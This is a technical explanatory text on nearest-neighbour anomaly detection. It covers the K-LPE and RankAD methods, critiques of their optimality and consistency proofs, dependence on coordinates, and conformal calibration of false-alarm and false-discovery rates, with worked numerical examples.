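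The false-alarm rate can fall below α when the nominal density has a plateau. Suppose the lowest density is a plateau that holds 20% of the probability. Every input there has a p-value of 0.2, so the rule flags none of them at α = 0.05 and its false-alarm rate is 0. Repeated values have a milder effect in Hero's analysis of the minimum-spanning-tree version of GEM. If a share ψ of the nominal probability sits on single points or other sets of zero volume, the false-alarm rate tends to (1 − ψ)α. For a sensor that returns exactly zero a fifth of the time, the rate at α = 0.05 tends to 0.04.

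"Uniformly" here means for all values of π, but only for one f1. Zhao and Saligrama claim optimality in their introduction when the anomaly density mixes the nominal density with "any other density (not necessarily uniform)". In their abstract, they more accurately call the other density "known". A different f1 produces a different p-value, and no single score is best for every f1.

A rule that flags low-density inputs can detect less signal than the best rule at the same α. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastrandea and colleagues, 2022) considers a particle physics example in which background events follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and signal events follow the same distribution shifted to mean 1. At α = 0.05, the low-density rule flags values below −1.96 or above 1.96 and detects 17% of the signal. Because the ratio f1/f0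 rises with x, the best rule for this signal flags only values above 1.645, and it detects 26%.

Root and colleagues at one point claim more than the theorem proves. They bound the miss rate by a quantity proportional to the volume of the accepted region, and conclude that the minimum-volume rule is uniformly most powerful. But minimising an upper bound on the miss rate does not necessarily minimise the miss rate. For example, the shifted bell curve has a bounded density, yet the one-sided rule beats the minimum-volume rule on it.

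### Scoring against a known alternative

If the user does know f1, the general p-value becomes a score based on the product f1(x)R(x)^d, which is proportional to the estimated ratio f1/f0. The score is the share of reference points where this product is at least as large as at the input:

p̂(η) = (1/n) · #{i : f1(x_i)R(x_i)^d ≥ f1(η)R(η)^d}.

In the hand example, the reference points are at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and K = 2. If f1 is proportional to x, the products of x and the second-neighbour distance at these points are 2, 2, 3, 8 and 40. An input at 5 has a second-neighbour distance of 2, so its product is 10. Only the reference point at 8 has a product at least that large, so the score is 0.2, compared with 0.6 for a uniform f1. The input is more suspicious than under a uniform f1 because anomalies are more common at 5 than at the four smaller reference points.

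The power d, which is missing from Zhao and Saligrama's footnote, makes no difference in one dimension but matters greatly in higher dimensions. In ten dimensions, neighbours that are 10% farther away indicate a density 2.6 times lower. The anomaly density f1 must also be 2.6 times lower for the two effects to cancel. Without the power, a factor of 1.1 would be enough, so the score would give f1 far too much weight.

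The consistency theorem doesn't cover this score, because Zhao and Saligrama restrict the proof to a uniform f1. The argument should extend to any known f1 that is smooth and bounded away from zero, since multiplying by a known function adds no sampling error. In practice, the requirement that f1 be known is harder to meet than the other two.

### The optimal region depends on the coordinates

A user who ranks inputs by density implicitly assumes that f1 is uniform, even without a particular f1 in mind. Whether f1 is uniform depends on how the user measures the input.

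Let the nominal density be f0(x) = 2x for x between 0 and 1. The density is lowest near 0 and the probability below x is x², so at α = 0.05 the minimum-volume rule flags inputs below √0.05 = 0.224. If the instrument records x² instead of x, the recorded value is below s with probability s, so its density is 1 everywhere and no region has lower density than another. If the instrument records x⁴, the density is highest near 0, and the rule flags the largest values.

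| Recorded value | Nominal density of the recorded value | Inputs flagged at α = 0.05 | Power if anomalies are uniform in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2x | x below 0.224 | 0.224 |
| x² | 1 | no preferred region | 0.05 if it flags 5% at random |
| x⁴ | 1/(2x²) | x above 0.975 | 0.025 |

All three recordings contain the same information, since x can be recovered from any of them. They lead to different rules because a change of coordinates stretches some regions and compresses others. If y is the new coordinate, its density is the old density divided by |dy/dx|. In several dimensions the divisor is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, which is the factor by which the map changes volumes near the point.

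The theorem holds in every row, but the assumption about the anomalies changes. Anomalies that are uniform in x² have density 2x in terms of x, which is the nominal density, so nothing could distinguish them from nominal inputs. Anomalies that are uniform in x⁴ have density 4x³. The ratio of this density to f0 is 2x², so the best rule flags the largest values.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this observation into a general criticism of density-based detectors. They propose that, with unlimited data, the points a detector flags should not change under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates, because such a change leaves the underlying object the same. They then show that density badly violates this principle. Under weak assumptions, every distribution has a change of coordinates that makes it uniform. Another can give each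 point any chosen density, within mild limits, and so can completely reverse the ranking. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap two points while leaving the distribution unchanged.

A detector that obeys the principle and uses only the nominal distribution must give the same verdict before and after the exchange in the last result. Since the exchange doesn't change the distribution, the detector must treat the two points alike. The same holds for any other pair inside the region where the distribution has positive density, so the detector must either accept all of these points or flag all of them. The principle therefore rules out every useful detector that uses only the nominal distribution, whether or not it is based on density. A user has to supply something beyond the nominal sample, either an f1 or a set of coordinates in which a uniform f1 is reasonable.

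Le Lan and Dinh also give an example in ordinary pixel values. They generate 15,625 pixels with three colour channels. Almost all are shades of black, spread over a cube with a volume of 1,000. About one in a thousand is white, and all of these fall in a cube with a volume of 1. The white pixels are therefore just as dense as the black ones. One pixel in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, also in a cube with a volume of 1, which makes its density ten times lower. An exact density rule flags the dark grey pixels and accepts the white ones, which are the ones that stand out to a viewer. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but its densities require 1/1001.)

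K-LPE may give a different result from the exact density here. The sample has only about 16 white pixels, so with K = 50 the fiftieth neighbour of a white pixel is black and very far away. The white pixels then get the lowest scores. This matches the viewer's intuition, but it comes from an error in estimating the density. With enough data, the fiftieth neighbour would also be white and K-LPE would accept the white pixels.

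It is less clear how often the choice of coordinates harms detection in practice. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design input features to defeat a detector, but point out that camera tuning, high-dynamic-range processing and downsampling also transform images, with effects on anomaly detection that users may not fully understand. Kasieczka and colleagues tested the effect by training three kinds of detector on a two-dimensional version of their shifted bell curves. Two of them rank events by density. A normalizing flow does so explicitly, using a neural network that models the density, and an autoencoder does so implicitly, by compressing each event and measuring how badly it can reconstruct it. Both performed reasonably in the original coordinates but failed to find the signal after a map that makes the background uniform. After another map, which uses the function tanh(x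 + 2), they systematically discarded the signal. The physicists describe these maps as contrived, but they report smaller, still non-negligible effects with realistic variables from simulated particle collisions.

Their third detector was a classifier trained to separate pure background from a sample containing 10% signal. It performed equally well in all three coordinate systems because such a classifier estimates a likelihood ratio. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The general p-value is also unaffected by a change of coordinates, as long as the user converts f1 along with the data. But training the classifier requires a sample that contains some anomalies, which a detector trained on nominal data alone doesn't have.

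Linear changes of coordinates do not change the exact p-value, because they multiply every volume by the same constant. They can still affect K-LPE in a finite sample, because they can change which points are neighbours. For example, measuring one coordinate in millimetres instead of metres stretches that axis a thousandfold.

To get around the problem, *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) replaces the density with the gradient of the log-density with respect to the model's parameters. Changing coordinates adds a term to the log-density that doesn't involve the parameters, so the term disappears from the gradient. This works only for models with parameters to differentiate with respect to, and K-LPE has none.

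Le Lan and Dinh also discuss a concurrent paper that attributes the observed failures of density models to errors in the models and assumes that anomalies lie entirely outside the region where the nominal distribution can produce inputs. If the assumption holds, the choice of coordinates causes no difficulty for exact densities, because a density of zero remains zero after any smooth change of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh doubt the assumption, since adding even slight Gaussian noise to images makes the nominal and anomalous distributions overlap. But that overlap may have negligible probability, so an accurate detector could still separate nearly all inputs. Their argument is stronger for anomalies that are rare combinations of ordinary values, which do lie where the nominal density is positive.

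### How the consistency proof works

The consistency theorem states that, for a suitable K, the K-LPE score at any fixed input η converges to p(η) with probability one. The detector's false-alarm rate and power then converge to those of the optimal rule, because the two rules can make different decisions only at inputs with p-values close to α.

K-LPE as described earlier finds neighbours for the input and the reference points in the same set, so their distances depend on each other. To avoid this, Zhao and Saligrama prove their theorem for a modified score rather than the version they recommend using. They split the sample into two halves, S1 and S2, of about m points each. The input's neighbours come from S2, while the neighbours of each point in S1 come from the rest of S1. The score is the share of points in S1 whose K-th neighbour distance is at least the input's.

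The proof starts with ε-LPE, which counts neighbours within a radius ε. The average score is the probability that η has at least as many neighbours as a randomly chosen nominal point x. It is enough to show that comparing these counts almost always gives the same result as comparing f0(η) with f0(x).

The number of neighbours of x has a binomial distribution with m trials and success probability q(x), the nominal probability inside the ball around x. By the Chernoff bound, this count is probably close to its mean, m·q(x). In the proof, the ball shrinks as m grows, so that it holds about m^(2/5) points where the density is 1, and the count may differ from its mean by a proportion of m^(−1/6). With m = 1,000,000, these values are 251 points and 10%, and the bound on the probability of a larger deviation in one direction is 0.28.

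The proof then connects q(x) to the density at the centre of the ball. A Taylor expansion approximates f0 near x by its value, slope and curvature at x. The slope term cancels because a ball is symmetrical, which leaves an error that depends on the curvature and the square of the radius. As m grows, the ball shrinks and this error disappears. Comparing counts then gives the same result as comparing densities, except for points whose density is almost the same as the input's. These points become a negligible share of the sample if f0 has no plateaus.

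The step from ε-LPE to K-LPE uses the fact that a point has at least K neighbours within ε exactly when its K-th neighbour distance is at most ε. If η has at least K neighbours within ε and x has at most K, then η has the shorter K-th neighbour distance, apart from ties. The proof needs a K between the two expected counts, and the K it uses depends on the unknown density f0(η).

The argument so far concerns the average score over possible samples. For the score from a single sample, the proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any quantity that changes only slightly when one data point changes. Replacing one point in S1 affects the distances of the other points that have it among their K nearest neighbours. To bound the number of these points, the proof covers the space with γ narrow cones that meet at the replaced point (six are enough in the plane). Within each cone, at most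 K points can have the replaced point among their K nearest neighbours, so the replacement changes the score by at most about Kγ/m.

This step holds the input's distance R(η) fixed, because that distance depends only on S2. Root and colleagues state the corresponding lemma for the randomness in both halves, but their proof changes only points in S1. Replacing one point in S2 can change R(η), and therefore any number of the comparisons.

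### The claim to need no smoothness

Zhao and Saligrama list as one of K-LPE's main features that it requires no assumptions about the smoothness or continuity of the densities. The algorithm needs no such assumptions and runs on any data with a distance, but the consistency theorem assumes two conditions that they call "smoothness conditions".

| Assumption | Its role in the proof | A case where it fails |
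|---|---|---|
| Reference points are independent draws from f0 | Makes the neighbour counts binomial | Successive video frames |
| f1 is uniform in the chosen coordinates | Makes the p-value depend only on f0 | The shifted bell curve |
| f0 has no plateaus | Makes near-ties in density rare | A uniform distribution |
| The curvature of f0 is bounded | Controls the Taylor expansion | A density with a sharp spike |
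| f0 is at least β > 0 wherever it is not zero | Keeps neighbour counts from being too small | Tails that fade gradually to zero |

The last assumption excludes an ordinary Gaussian, whose density has no positive minimum. Truncating the distribution to the unit cube gives it a positive minimum, but that minimum may be tiny. For the Gaussian in the unit square, the density in the corners is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

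The assumptions also do not ensure that the score converges to the p-value at the edges of the support. Take f0(x) = 1.5 − x between 0 and 1. It has no curvature, no plateaus and a minimum of 0.5, so it meets every condition on f0. The density is highest at 0, so the p-value there is 1. But an input at 0 has neighbours only on one side, so its K-th neighbour is about twice as far away as it would be at an interior point with the same density. Its score therefore converges to 0.156 instead of 1, because 0.156 is the probability that the density is at most 0.75, half the density at 0.

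The theorem is false as stated, because convergence does not hold for every input in the cube. In this example it fails only at the end point 0, which has probability zero and so doesn't affect the detector's power in the limit. In a finite sample, though, every input within about one neighbour distance of a sharp edge appears to lie in a sparser region than it does.

Root and colleagues drop the lower bound β and instead require f0 to have two continuous derivatives, with bounded slope and curvature. If these conditions also hold across the edge of the cube, the density must fall smoothly to zero there, and the counterexample no longer applies. The revised theorem is sounder, but it depends more explicitly on smoothness.

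Zhao and Saligrama also claim that K-LPE adapts to data that lie on a lower-dimensional surface. Their definition of the p-value handles this case by giving 0 to any input that is off the surface and in a region where anomalies can occur, but their theorem does not apply because such data have no density on the full cube. In a closing remark, they say that measuring distances along the surface leads to faster convergence, but they don't prove this separately.

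### How much data the bounds require

McDiarmid's inequality gives an explicit limit on how far the score strays from its average. With K = cm^(2/5), the probability of a deviation greater than δ is at most

2 exp(−2δ²m^(1/5)/(c²γ²)).

In the plane, γ = 6. With c = 1 and δ = 0.1, 95% confidence requires a bound of 0.05 or less, so m^(1/5) must be at least 36 × ln(40)/0.02, or about 6,640. This means m must be at least about 1.3 × 10¹⁹, and the full sample is twice as large. Below about 3 × 10¹⁵ points per half, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information.

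A tolerance δ of 0.1 is also too coarse for a threshold of 0.05. Because m grows with the tenth power of 1/δ, reducing δ to 0.01 raises m to about 10²⁹. Similarly, m grows with the tenth power of the number of cones. In three dimensions, each cone covers 6.7% of all directions, so at least 15 cones are needed and m is at least 10²³ for the original δ of 0.1.

The part of the proof that uses the Chernoff bound also requires a large sample. Its guarantee fails with probability at most exp(−βm^(1/15)/2), where β is the minimum of the density and m is the number of points. For a density that fills the unit cube, β can be at most 1, and with β = 1 it takes about 5 × 10¹¹ points to bring this bound down to 0.05. For the Gaussian in the unit square, it takes about 10¹⁵⁶ points because the density is tiny in the corners.

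These numbers come from the proof and don't measure the detector's actual performance. McDiarmid's inequality assumes that every replaced point has the largest possible effect, whereas most have much less. Zhao and Saligrama compared K-LPE with the optimal ROC curve for a nominal mixture of two elongated Gaussians and a broad, nearly uniform anomaly distribution. With K = 6 and only 160 training points, the average curve over 15 trials was very close to the optimum. This is good evidence that the bound is far too pessimistic in this case, though the example is two-dimensional and its anomalies are distributed almost exactly as the score assumes.

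The theorem therefore supports the claim that K-LPE's errors disappear for smooth densities as the number of reference points grows, but it doesn't establish whether 1,000 or 100,000 points are enough.

### RankAD's guarantees

RankAD trains a function g to imitate the nearest-neighbour ranking. Root and colleagues state that the probability of an error of ε or more in its score is at most exp(−2nε²). For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this bound requires only 150 training points in any number of dimensions. But RankAD learns from nearest-neighbour scores, and the bound for those scores required 10¹⁹ points in two dimensions.

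The difference comes from a step in the proof. Root and colleagues first show that a function that minimises the expected training loss ranks points by density. They then apply this result to the function that RankAD learns from n points, and to the function it would learn if one point changed. If both functions ranked every point perfectly, changing one point would alter the score by at most 1/n, and McDiarmid's inequality would give the stated bound.

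A function learned from a finite sample has no such guarantee. Changing one point alters its neighbours' distances, which changes the scores used for training, and the new g may reorder many points at once. The bound in effect assumes that the user already knows the correct density order and only has to estimate a proportion. It leaves out the error in learning the order, which is the hard part of the problem. On the synthetic problem described earlier, RankAD's AUROC was slightly below the best possible value, which a perfect ranking would have reached.

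The weaker claim, that RankAD's score converges to the p-value, is more plausible, but its proof is also incomplete. The proof shows that the average loss approaches its minimum, but the ranking result covers only an exact minimiser, and a loss close to the minimum can still leave some pairs in the wrong order. The proof also assumes that training uses all pairs of points. The experiments use three levels and no pairs within a level, so the theorem doesn't describe the detector that Root and colleagues tested.

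A further theorem addresses the false-alarm rate and does not require g to rank points correctly. It states that, with probability 1 − δ over the training sample, the rate is at most about

α + (2/n)(k + 1 + log₂(n/δ)),

where k measures how rich the class of candidate functions is. The bound applies to a slightly smaller flagged region, because an input must exceed the threshold by a small margin to count. For n = 2,000 and α = δ = 0.05, the excess is 0.016 plus k/1,000.

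This bound shrinks too quickly with n to be right in general. For a single function fixed in advance (k = 0), a negligible margin and a million training points, the theorem allows an excess of only 0.00005 over α = 0.05. But the threshold is a sample quantile, so the false-alarm rate it produces varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000,000), or 0.00022. The rate therefore exceeds the bound in about 40% of samples, when the theorem permits 5%. The error seems to arise because the proof uses a counting argument that suits a threshold with no training points beyond it, whereas here 5% lie beyond it. Users of RankAD should therefore measure its false-alarm rate on nominal data kept out of training.

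## Setting the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate

K-LPE flags an input when its score is at most α. Zhao and Saligrama claim only that the false-alarm rate approaches α as the sample grows. In a finite sample, one small error raises the rate and another lowers it.

One error comes from leaving the input itself out of the count, which can push the false-alarm rate above α. Take n = 109 reference points and α = 0.05. The detector flags an input when its score is at most 0.05, which happens when no more than 5 reference points have a K-th neighbour distance as large as the input's, since 5/109 is 0.046 and 6/109 is 0.055. Suppose that the input is nominal and that all 110 distances are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. The input's distance is then equally likely to take any rank. The detector flags the input if its distance is among the six largest, which is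 one place too many, so the false-alarm rate is 6/110, or 0.055. The excess matters most in small samples. At α = 0.05, the rate is 2/21, or 0.095, for n = 20, and 51/1,001, or 0.051, for n = 1,000.

The other error arises because the distances are not quite exchangeable. A new input has n candidate neighbours but a reference point has only n − 1, which lowers the false-alarm rate slightly. The rate in the example is therefore at most 0.055, as proved below.

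### The conformal p-value

Both errors disappear if the user keeps a separate calibration set, as in Sricharan and Hero's bipartite method, and counts the input along with the N calibration points. The conformal p-value is

p̂(η) = (1 + #{j : R(c_j) ≥ R(η)}) / (N + 1),

where c_1, …, c_N are the calibration points and R is the distance to the K-th neighbour in the reference set. The detector flags the input if p̂(η) ≤ α. Sricharan and Hero's own score lacks the two added ones.

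According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025), Laxhammar introduced conformal anomaly detection in 2014, and Laxhammar and Falkman proposed the version with a separate calibration set in 2015. Both works were about detecting unusual trajectories. *Conformal Prediction based Spectral Clustering* (2019) describes a detector by the same two researchers that compares each trajectory with its nearest neighbours.

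The false-alarm guarantee follows from exchangeability. With the reference set fixed, R is a fixed function. If the N calibration points and a nominal input are exchangeable, as independent draws from one distribution are, then so are their N + 1 distances. Let k be α(N + 1) rounded down. The detector flags the input when at most k of the N + 1 distances, including the input's own, are at least as large as the input's. At most k of the N + 1 points can meet this condition, because the point with the (k + 1)th largest distance has at least k + 1 distances at least as large as its own, and so does every point ranked below it. The input is equally likely to be any of the N + 1 points, so the detector flags it with probability at most k/(N + 1), which is at most α.

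The proof holds for any sample size, any K, any number of dimensions and any density, without the smoothness conditions that the consistency theorem needs. It also works for any other score fixed before the user looks at the calibration set, including RankAD's. Choosing the K that gives the best results on the calibration points breaks this condition.

With 99 calibration points and α = 0.05, k is 5, so the detector flags an input when at most 4 calibration points are at least as far from their neighbours as the input is. The false-alarm rate is exactly 5/100 if there are no ties. With fewer than 19 calibration points, the detector cannot flag anything at this α, because the smallest possible p-value, 1/(N + 1), is above 0.05.

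The guarantee does not limit how many out-of-distribution inputs the detector misses. A detector that ignored the input and drew its score at random would also satisfy it, but would catch only 5% of out-of-distribution inputs. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that validity does not depend on how well the score separates anomalies from nominal data, but power does.

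### How much one calibration set can mislead

The 5% in the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. The threshold computed from the user's one set may give a higher or lower false-alarm rate.

With 99 calibration points, the threshold is the fifth-largest calibration distance, and the realized rate is the nominal probability beyond it. If the sample happens to contain few isolated points, the threshold is too low and the detector raises too many alarms for as long as it stays in use. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use an earlier result that gives the distribution of the realized rate exactly. For distances without ties, it is a Beta distribution with parameters k and N + 1 − k. When α(N + 1) is a whole number, its mean is α and its standard deviation is √(α(1 − α)/(N + 2)). At α = 0.05 this gives:

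| Calibration points | Flag when at most this many are as far | Standard deviation of the realized rate | Chance that it exceeds 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4 | 0.022 | 28% |
| 999 | 49 | 0.007 | 8% |
| 9,999 | 499 | 0.002 | below 0.01% |

With a threshold set from N calibration points, the actual false-alarm rate typically differs from the target α by a fraction of roughly 1/√(Nα). A target of 0.005 therefore needs ten times as many calibration points as a target of 0.05 for the same relative precision.

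A user who wants more than an average guarantee can lower the permitted count. With 99 calibration points, flagging an input only when at most one of them is as far out keeps the realized rate at or below 0.05 for 96% of calibration sets. This lowers the average rate to 0.02, which reduces power. The reduction is smaller with 999 points, where lowering the limit from 49 to 40 gives at least 90% confidence that the realized rate is at or below 0.05, with an average rate of 0.041.

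These limits apply to one value of α chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that they are valid for every α at once, with a stated confidence over the draw of the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration points and 90% confidence, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

### Testing many inputs at once

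A detector in regular use tests thousands of inputs. When anomalies are rare, most of its alarms may be false, as in the earlier worked example. Someone who has to investigate each alarm may care less about the false-alarm rate than about the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate for a batch of m inputs. It sorts their p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the target rate. It then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. The threshold is therefore stricter when few inputs in the batch look anomalous than when many do.

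This requires very small p-values, which a small calibration set cannot produce. With m = 1,000 and q = 0.1, flagging a single input requires a p-value of at most 0.0001, and so at least 9,999 calibration points. With 999 calibration points, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure flags either at least ten inputs or none.

The p-values also all depend on the same calibration set, so if its distances happen to be short, every input in the batch looks more anomalous than it should. Bates and colleagues show that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid under this form of dependence, keeping the false discovery rate at or below q on average over calibration sets.

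Other procedures fail, including Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any anomalies. The test assumes that the p-values are independent, but they share small errors that accumulate in the sum. Bates and colleagues calculate that, for large batches three times the size of the calibration set, a test meant to have a 5% error rate raises a false alarm for 20.5% of batches that contain no anomalies. They give a corrected version of the test for this case.

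They also measured how much the false discovery rate varies between users. From each of seven benchmark data sets, they drew training and calibration sets for many simulated users, and gave each user 100 test sets in which 10% of the inputs were outliers. The calibration sets had at most 2,000 points. They scored inputs with an isolation forest, which rates an input as more anomalous the fewer random splits it takes to separate it from the rest of the data. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a target of 0.2 and a correction for the estimated share of nominal inputs. The table gives results for four of the data sets. One user in ten had a false discovery rate above the "90th percentile" figure.

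| Data set | Ordinary p-values: 90th percentile | Ordinary p-values: power | Adjusted p-values: 90th percentile | Adjusted p-values: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.228 | 0.981 | 0.198 | 0.980 |
| Credit card | 0.228 | 0.679 | 0.202 | 0.611 |
| Digits | 0.266 | 0.417 | 0.173 | 0.096 |
| Cover | 0.297 | 0.012 | 0.148 | 0.006 |

With ordinary p-values, the mean false discovery rate was between 0.099 and 0.202 on these four data sets, so the average guarantee held, allowing for sampling error. The adjusted p-values protected nearly all users but reduced power by more than three quarters on the digits data. A calibrated detector can still miss most outliers. On Cover, the detector met its error target on average but caught about 1% of the outliers.

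The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can be applied only once the whole batch is available. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that there are versions for inputs that arrive one at a time, but that these are more conservative because each decision is made without the later p-values.

### Calibrating without a separate set

Setting points aside to choose the threshold leaves fewer for the reference set, which is a problem when nominal data are scarce. In *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024) study ways to use every point for both purposes. The leave-one-out version scores each nominal point with a detector built from all the others. The cross-conformal version divides the data into ten parts and scores each part with a detector built from the other nine. The bootstrap version draws random samples with replacement and scores each point using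 only detectors whose samples left it out.

They compared these methods with a plain split on eight data sets, using nearest-neighbour scores and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a target of 0.1. They drew 25 nominal data sets from each source and paired each with 100 test sets. Reusing the data helped most where there was little of it:

| Data set | Power with a split | Power with leave-one-out | False discovery rate with leave-one-out |
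|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 0.072 | 0.604 | 0.061 |
| Ionosphere | 0.006 | 0.275 | 0.061 |
| WDBC | 0.382 | 0.772 | 0.087 |
| Breast | 0.347 | 0.766 | 0.080 |

Much of the power that the cross-conformal and bootstrap versions gain over the split comes from their larger calibration sets, which allow finer-grained p-values. On the satellite data, with 6,435 observations, the split already had a power of 0.354, and the other versions reached only 0.36 to 0.37.

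Hennhöfer and Preisach describe all these p-values as approximations without a finite-sample guarantee. That caution is right for detectors in general, but for K-th neighbour distances the leave-one-out version does have a guarantee for single inputs. It is simply K-LPE with the two ones added:

p̂(η) = (1 + #{i : R(x_i) ≥ R(η)}) / (n + 1).

To see why, suppose we pool the n reference points with a nominal input and measure each point's distance to its K-th nearest neighbour among the other n. These n + 1 distances are exchangeable, so the earlier proof applies to them. Pooling leaves the input's own distance unchanged and can only shorten the reference points' distances, because each reference point gains one candidate neighbour. The distances that K-LPE stores are therefore at least as large as the pooled ones, so its count, and hence its p-value, is at least as large as the pooled version.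 The pooled p-value flags at most a share α of nominal inputs, so the leave-one-out p-value does too. The same reasoning applies to the averaged distance and proves the bound of 0.055 for the original rule with 109 points.

In the hand example with five reference points, K-LPE gave the input at 12 a score of 0 and flagged it at α = 0.05. The corrected p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. One of any six points has to be the most isolated, so five reference points cannot justify an alarm at the 5% level. This argument covers one input at a time, and the evidence that the false discovery rate stays under control for batches is still experimental.

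### Anomalies in the calibration data

A calibration set collected from real use may contain some anomalies that nobody noticed. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that the usual result is too few alarms. If the calibration set has n0 nominal points and n1 outliers, the false-alarm rate is at most

α − (n1/(n0 + 1)) · (1 − α − F),

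where F is the average share of the calibration outliers whose scores do not exceed the threshold. When the score works well, most of the outliers lie beyond the threshold, so F is small and the rate falls below α.

Suppose that 3 of the 99 calibration points are outliers with the largest distances. The detector still flags an input when at most 4 calibration points have at least as large a distance, but for a nominal input, 3 of those 4 are always the outliers. The detector therefore flags a nominal input only if it is one of the two most isolated of 97 nominal points, so the false-alarm rate drops from 0.05 to 2/97, or 0.021. With five such outliers, the detector never flags a nominal input and misses every anomaly less extreme than all five.

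Bashari and colleagues warn that contamination can raise the false-alarm rate if the outliers look more typical than nominal points. Lost power is a more serious danger, because their formula implies that the increase in false alarms is small. Even if F is 1, the bound in this example is only 5/97, or 0.052.

Deleting the most extreme calibration points to remove outliers also removes nominal points. If the 99 points were all nominal and the user deleted the three most isolated, the false-alarm rate would rise to 0.07. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person inspect the calibration points with the most extreme scores and delete only the confirmed outliers. They prove that this keeps the rate at or below about α if the person inspects at most α(n + 1) of the n calibration points and the remaining outliers look no more typical than nominal points.

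They tested the remedies on photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, with outliers from six other image collections and 100 random splits of each data set. The score used features from a trained neural network. The target false-alarm rate was 0.01, and the training data had the same share of outliers as the calibration data. Averaged over the six collections, the results were:

| Treatment of the calibration set | False-alarm rate, 1% outliers | False-alarm rate, 3% outliers | False-alarm rate, 5% outliers | Power at 5%, relative to no cleaning |
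|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 1.00 |
| Delete the most extreme points | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 4.16 |
| Inspect 50 points, delete confirmed outliers | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 1.79 |
| Delete every outlier (ideal) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 1.96 |

Unchecked deletion has the highest power only because it raises several times as many false alarms as the user asked for. Using the 50 inspections to build a small clean calibration set from randomly chosen points gave no power, because the smallest p-value that 50 points allow is 1/51, which is above the chosen false-alarm rate of 0.01.

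Anomalies in the reference set do not affect the false-alarm guarantee of a separate calibration set, because that guarantee holds for any fixed reference set. But if K or more of these anomalies lie close together, new anomalies of the same kind will have near neighbours in the reference set, and the detector may miss them.

### Drift and dependence over time

The guarantee requires new nominal inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration points. Exchangeability fails when the nominal distribution changes after calibration, for instance because a camera ages or a new group of customers arrives.

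A small change in the nominal inputs after calibration can greatly increase the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example of a Gaussian in the unit square, the rate rises from 0.05 to 0.125 if the standard deviation of the nominal inputs grows by 20%, from 0.1 to 0.12. For a round Gaussian in 20 dimensions, the same 20% growth raises the exact minimum-volume detector's rate from 0.05 to 0.35. A larger calibration set collected before the change would not help, since it would only estimate the outdated threshold more precisely.

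Repeating the calibration with recent nominal data solves the problem if someone can confirm that the data are nominal. Another approach reweights the old calibration points. *ConfHit* (2026) cites work by Tibshirani and colleagues in 2019 on single p-values under covariate shift, and by Jin and Candès on multiple testing. In the weighted p-value, each calibration point counts in proportion to w(x), the ratio of the new nominal density to the old one at that point, and the input's own weight w(η) replaces the added 1:

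p̂(η) = (w(η) + Σ_{j : R(c_j) ≥ R(η)} w(c_j)) / (w(η) + Σ_j w(c_j)).

The guarantee is exact only if the weight w is known. Estimating w from recent unlabelled inputs carries a risk specific to anomaly detection, because those inputs may include the anomalies the detector is meant to find. The estimated weight then increases where the anomalies lie, which raises their p-values and makes the detector less likely to flag them. Someone has to decide which changes count as nominal before reweighting can be correct.

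Dependence between inputs can raise the false-alarm rate above its target even when the overall distribution stays the same. Consecutive video frames, for example, are nearly identical. If the user randomly divides the frames of a few recordings between the reference and calibration sets, most calibration frames will have near-copies in the reference set and therefore very short neighbour distances. Frames from a new recording have no such copies, so the detector flags far more than 5% of them. Assigning each recording entirely to one set removes the near-copies, but the precision of the threshold then depends more on the number of recordings than on the number of frames.

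The p-values can help reveal such problems. While the calibration holds, nominal inputs produce p-values spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so a growing share of small ones means that either the nominal distribution has drifted or anomalies have become more common. Hennhöfer and colleagues discuss conformal martingales, which use a sequence of p-values to detect such change points. Someone still has to examine the flagged inputs to tell drift from an increase in anomalies.

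## Choosing K and the distance in high dimensions

The user of K-LPE must choose the number of neighbours K and the distance, as well as α. The conformal false-alarm guarantee holds for any K and any distance fixed before calibration, so these choices affect only the detector's power. They become harder as the dimension d grows.

### How the best K depends on the dimension

As explained earlier, a small K makes the density estimate noisy, while a large K widens the ball around the point and blurs together places with different densities. With n reference points, the squared relative error of the estimate is roughly

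1/K + B · (K/n)^(4/d),

where B depends on how sharply the density curves. The term 1/K is the noise. The other term is the blurring, which grows with the square of the ball's radius. The radius grows as (K/n)^(1/d), so the squared error from blurring grows as (K/n)^(4/d). The sum is smallest when K is proportional to n^(4/(d+4)), a standard result in density estimation.

If we ignore the constant of proportionality, the best K for 400 reference points is 54 in two dimensions, 5.5 in ten and 1.1 in 256. The constant depends on the density. At the centre of a two-dimensional Gaussian, including it increases the best K from 54 to 68.

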